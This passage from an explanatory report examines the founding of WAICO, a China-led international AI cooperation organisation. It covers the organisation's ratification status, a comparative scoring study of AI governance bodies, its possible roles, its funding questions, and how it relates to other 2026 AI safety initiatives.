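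Of the countries that have not joined, the United States has stated its general position most clearly. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN and again in New Delhi. He gave both speeches before the founding agreement opened for signature, so they are a reason to expect the United States to stay out, but not a formal answer to an invitation.

The other governments' reasons for staying out are harder to establish. A government may reject Chinese leadership, think the UN and GPAI are enough, or be waiting to see the budget and the first few projects before it commits. The eight late signatories still became founding members, so governments have lost little by waiting so far.

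### Two approvals and a missing third

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved ratification on 6 November, almost four months after the signing. Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to ratify. He called this proof of China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment" as the country that had proposed WAICO and would host it.

Russia approved the agreement in a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and published on 18 November. The government decided to "accept" the agreement and instructed its Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov and Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). A state that accepts a treaty consents to be bound by it, normally with the same legal effect as ratification. Governments often use acceptance when they do not need a vote in parliament.

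If WAICO's agreement follows that practice, China and Russia provide two of the three ratifications it needs. The notification matters because a state must both approve a treaty at home and formally communicate its consent to be bound internationally. Russia's instruction suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives such notices.

The November reports mention no third approval, so the agreement had probably not entered into force by the end of that month. Any other signatory could provide the missing ratification, and a government that can act by decree, as Russia's did, could do so quickly, without waiting for a parliamentary session.

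### How far the preparations have got

China's wording is the best evidence that WAICO has not started work. On 17 July the Foreign Ministry promised to get it running as early as possible, according to a headline carried alongside National Business Daily's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Almost four months later, Guo still spoke of advancing its "preparation and establishment" and moving it towards operation. He mentioned no secretary-general, office building, budget or date for a first Council meeting.

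Some of these gaps follow from the lack of ratification. Until the agreement takes effect, WAICO legally has no members, and so no Council to fill posts or approve a budget. Signatories can still prepare, and governments setting up an international organisation often agree on an interim team to draft the rules, look for premises and line up candidates for senior posts, so that the new council can approve everything at its first meeting. China, as host, would be the obvious country to lead this work.

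SESEC describes WAICO's Shanghai headquarters as permanent and pairs it with the World Data Organization in Beijing, with data governance based in the capital and AI cooperation in the country's commercial centre. Kazakhstan's regional office is still only a proposal, and the Council would presumably have to approve it.

Training courses may therefore begin under China's name before WAICO's, so a course held in Shanghai in 2027 would not by itself show that WAICO was operating. Better signs would be a Council decision, a budget that members other than China help fund, or a Secretariat with its own staff.

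The International Organization for Mediation, a China-backed body in Hong Kong that helps settle international disputes, got through these steps faster. Governments signed its founding convention on 30 May 2025. The convention entered into force three months later, at the end of August, legally establishing the organisation, which opened its headquarters in October. WAICO took more than three months to obtain even its host's approval.

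The mediation body, however, had a preparatory office working in Hong Kong from early 2023, more than two years before its treaty was signed. WAICO went from a public proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year, which left far less time to settle practical arrangements beforehand.

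## What do analysts expect WAICO to become?

The most systematic forecast of WAICO's role appeared in June 2026, a month before the signing. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the organisation with fourteen other AI instruments and institutions and concluded that China had designed it for a position no existing organisation held. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The paper also made three predictions that can now be checked against the treaty and the list of members.

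### How the study placed WAICO

Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal UN bodies, regional or club-based initiatives from the Global South, and China's own initiatives. They read each one's public documents and scored how strongly it emphasises various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the principles go into a single index:

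orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2.0. A text would get that score if it had full marks for those last three and for safety, but none for rights.

Breadth measures how open membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Development is scored separately, from 0 to 2, by how much a body emphasizes closing the AI divide. Formalization runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a defined membership, voting rules, a budget, a secretariat and a published charter. The table shows eight of the fifteen cases.

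| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
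| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the 2023 Initiative combine full openness with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development. Since the Initiative is a declaration, WAICO would be the first organisation to do so.

A closer reading of the scores suggests that the gap is less empty than it looks. UNESCO's recommendation is half a point from China's Initiative, so the two could be level if a coder changed one score by one step. The formula also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text giving full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. Guey and colleagues reply that the UN bodies base their work on human rights, while WAICO asks for no such commitment. They also reply that the International Telecommunication Union, though it works on the digital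 divide and is open to all states, is a technical agency and not a general forum for AI governance.

The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether other coders would give the same scores, and that it chose its two main axes in advance. It covers only fifteen cases, while other researchers have counted more than a hundred institutions in the field. It also scored WAICO on declared intentions but several comparators on negotiated law, which tends to be more specific.

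The breadth score is especially easy to misread because it measures an organization's entry rule, not its actual membership. WAICO scores twice as high as GPAI on breadth, even though GPAI has 46 member countries and WAICO has 38.

### Three predictions and a new score

Guey and colleagues correctly predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies. None of the 37 named members belongs to the OECD. Under the grouping the UN has traditionally used in its economic reports, 29 are developing economies and eight are economies in transition (Russia, Belarus, Georgia, Serbia and the four Central Asian members).

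They also expected no political or values test for entry, and Article 10 contains none. But the Council must approve applications, so members could still reject a state for political reasons.

They also predicted that WAICO and GPAI would share few members. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, and the unnamed 38th member of WAICO could raise the total to four at most. The two membership lists together contain 80 countries, so fewer than 4% are on both. If governments had joined each body at random, the two would share about nine members on average.

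These were fairly safe predictions. Guey and colleagues knew of reports about which regions China was inviting members from, and they deliberately turned those reports into predictions instead of coding them as facts. The two predictions about membership are also closely related, because GPAI's members are mostly OECD countries and an organisation of developing countries was bound to share few members with it.

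They attribute a small overlap to governments' own choices, since WAICO is open to all. That can explain why Germany is outside WAICO, but it explains less well why Belarus is outside GPAI, whose members decide by consensus whom to admit.

The formalization score of 1 is now out of date. The table below applies the same five criteria first to the signed text and then to what exists in practice.

| Criterion | Position since the signing | On paper | In practice |
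|---|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Governments have signed a founding agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Secretariat | The agreement creates one, but China has announced no head or staff | 1 | 0 |
| Budget | The agreement lists sources of money but no amounts | 0 | 0 |
| Voting rules | Consensus first, then two-thirds, but no Council yet exists to vote | 1 | 0 |
| Defined membership | The agreement sets an entry procedure, but nobody is legally a member before it takes effect | 1 | 0 |
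| **Total** | | **4** | **1** |

WAICO now scores the same as GPAI on the scale and higher than the UN's panel and Dialogue, although the Dialogue has already met and WAICO's Council has not. A more generous scorer could count the article on funding as a budget and give WAICO a 5, the same score as the EU AI Act, which has legal force. The scale is useful for tracking whether the parts of an organisation exist, but it gives little idea of how much the organisation can do.

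### Rival, UN partner or caucus

Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western-led bodies, a complement to the UN and a coordinating forum for the Global South.

WAICO could be a rival to bodies such as GPAI because it removes the values test that keeps many governments out of them. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call it "competitive regime creation" when dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat the rivalry as commercial, arguing that countries that set standards give their own companies an edge. If Chinese rules spread, they expect Chinese companies to export their models more easily and American ones to face higher costs and more friction.

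But WAICO has not so far drawn countries away from Western-led bodies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined without leaving GPAI, and WAICO has no evident power to impose standards on them. Wong and Fedasiuk were writing about Chinese AI diplomacy as a whole, two months before the signing. Chinese and American companies would compete for these markets even if WAICO never opened.

The argument that WAICO will become a UN partner rests on its declared priorities and on UN bodies' lack of money for practical help. Yet China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a Caixin report, presented WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". An organisation outside the UN can still help carry out UN programmes, so WAICO's legal position is little guide to whether it will become a UN partner.

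A clash of priorities is the more serious problem. Guey and colleagues point out that the UN puts more weight on rights than WAICO does, and that the two could compete for the loyalty of developing countries. They could also compete for officials' time, since a small ministry with two or three AI specialists cannot send them to every course and meeting. Donors may not want to pay for two similar programmes.

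Guey and colleagues think the coordinating forum fits the evidence best. They describe WAICO as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could agree on a common position and then take it to larger forums. Basu (2026) takes a similar view in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He expects China to build preliminary agreement inside WAICO and use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

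China and Zambia already lead an informal caucus for this, a group of friends that Basu says includes eighty countries and UN entities. WAICO has fewer than half as many members, but it will have staff, a budget and regular Council meetings. Its 38 members would have about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, too few to pass a resolution but enough to influence negotiations over one.

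Holding that bloc together would be difficult. Brazil and Iran have little in common in foreign policy, and India, Nigeria and Egypt are outside it. Basu argues that many developing countries will consider China's state-centred approach but also value human rights safeguards and prefer to deal with several powers at once. A decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace did not fully win them over.

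Basu also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. About 30 have since signed, so that judgement needs updating, though more than three-quarters of developing countries are still outside WAICO. His point about hedging has proved more accurate.

The caucus is the most convincing of the three roles, but it is a forecast of how China will use WAICO. The published priorities are mainly training and matching supply with demand, and WAICO could run courses for years without its members ever agreeing on a common position.

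### Chinese technology and standards

WAICO's supporters argue that it gives more countries a say. *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, a July column in China Economic Net by the Karachi-based writer Hasan Muhammad, presents it as a move from "unilateral governance" towards something more representative. The state-run site China.org.cn made a similar argument in *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), citing Xi's comparison of AI development to a symphony that no country should perform solo.

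Sytnik (2026), a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, is more doubtful in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. She writes that most states take part in discussing the rules for AI, while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. WAICO looks equal because each member has a vote in its Council, but she asks whether the Global South will turn its numbers into technological strength or China will simply extend its influence.

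SESEC raises the same question about standards and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative. If, for example, WAICO trained a country's officials on one Chinese model and then helped them build a health service around it, the country would have to retrain the staff and rebuild the service to change supplier.

Basu thinks WAICO will probably expand China's existing network of AI cooperation centres, which includes a BRICS centre that opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and another with Laos. He also warns that, wherever customers use it, a Chinese language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest. Governments from Iran to India have tightened control of the internet, but he attributes this mainly to their domestic politics rather than to China.

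Low prices do much to offset these worries. Basu accepts that Chinese companies often offer cheaper systems that are easier to deploy. Feng and Zhang (2026), in *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, report that a senior UN official and a technology practitioner from Uzbekistan praised Chinese options as "accessible, affordable and applicable". Global Times, which published the article, is Chinese state media and had a strong interest in printing the praise, but low cost plainly appeals to a government with a small budget.

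Many Chinese models are also open, so anyone can download them, run them on local servers and retrain them. A government that does this depends less on the supplier than one that rents access to a closed model. But this requires skilled engineers, and a ministry without them will probably use the model unchanged, including any censorship built into it.

WAICO's training would reduce dependence if it taught engineers to compare and modify models from any country, but increase it if the courses were built around one company's products. Members could align their rules with the standards of the international bodies that China endorsed in its 2025 Action Plan, or adopt Chinese standards because the equipment already follows them.

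### Who will pay

Before the founding agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues listed who would fund WAICO and who would make its decisions among its unanswered questions. They cited Basu and a 2025 *Nature* editorial whose title urged other countries to engage with China on AI governance. The agreement has since answered most of the second question, but for funding it lists only the sources.

If each of WAICO's 38 members paid €20,000 a year, which is GPAI's fee, the total would be €760,000. That might cover a small office and some courses, but it would not buy much computing power for the poorer members. WAICO will need much larger contributions from its richer members or a generous donor, and China is the obvious source of either.

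Heavy Chinese funding would give China influence beyond what the voting rules provide. Members may hesitate to oppose the government that pays for their training, and the Secretariat may avoid projects that its main funder dislikes. Such funding would not be improper, since a country that proposes and hosts an organisation often supports it in its early years. More contributors would reduce the problem, which gives wealthy countries a practical reason to take part, but so far no large Western economy has done so.

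### Frontier risks without the United States

WAICO is poorly placed to deal with the most advanced AI systems. The companies with the strongest models are American, the United States is not a member, and WAICO has no specific safety function. Even if its members agreed on a test for dangerous capabilities, they could not require OpenAI or Google to run it, though each could make the test a condition for selling in its own market.

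Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in May that the United States and China would have to lay the foundation for a global conversation about AI risks. He added that the two countries could not make AI safe on their own, because some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, require worldwide action.

If Washington and Beijing agreed on basic precautions, WAICO could help its members put them into practice, for instance by training laboratory inspectors or the officials who respond to AI incidents. It could also work on the risks of open models, many of which come from companies under the Chinese government's authority. This would not require American consent, but China would have to accept scrutiny of its own companies in an organisation it largely funds.

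### Fragmentation and the other 2026 initiatives

When Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, he said that AI governance was fragmented. Whether another organisation makes the fragmentation worse depends partly on whether it does work that others neglect. Guey and colleagues have fairly good evidence that Western and like-minded bodies neglect the AI divide. Six of the eight in their sample scored 0 out of 2 for attention to it, and the other two scored 1. The United States has also withdrawn from some work of this kind. Basu notes that at the start of 2026 it left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills.

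The UN bodies give the divide full attention, so WAICO would add resources and practical help more than a new idea. Guey and colleagues also cite earlier research by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, who found that having several forums has real drawbacks but lets them experiment and adapt. Extra training courses do little harm, but incompatible standards would do more, because a Kenyan company selling both in Europe and to other WAICO members might have to test the same product twice. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia would have a reason to object to such standards because they belong to both WAICO and GPAI.

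Three initiatives from the autumn of 2026 deal more directly with AI's risks. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, as a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Accord covers the companies that WAICO cannot reach, but other governments have no vote in it.

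The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. WAICO has a treaty and far more member states, but no comparable promise on testing or incidents.

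On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had welcomed WAICO in Shanghai four months earlier but evidently did not think it had met that need. WAICO's members could prepare a joint position for talks on the framework, which would be an early test of whether they can act as a caucus.
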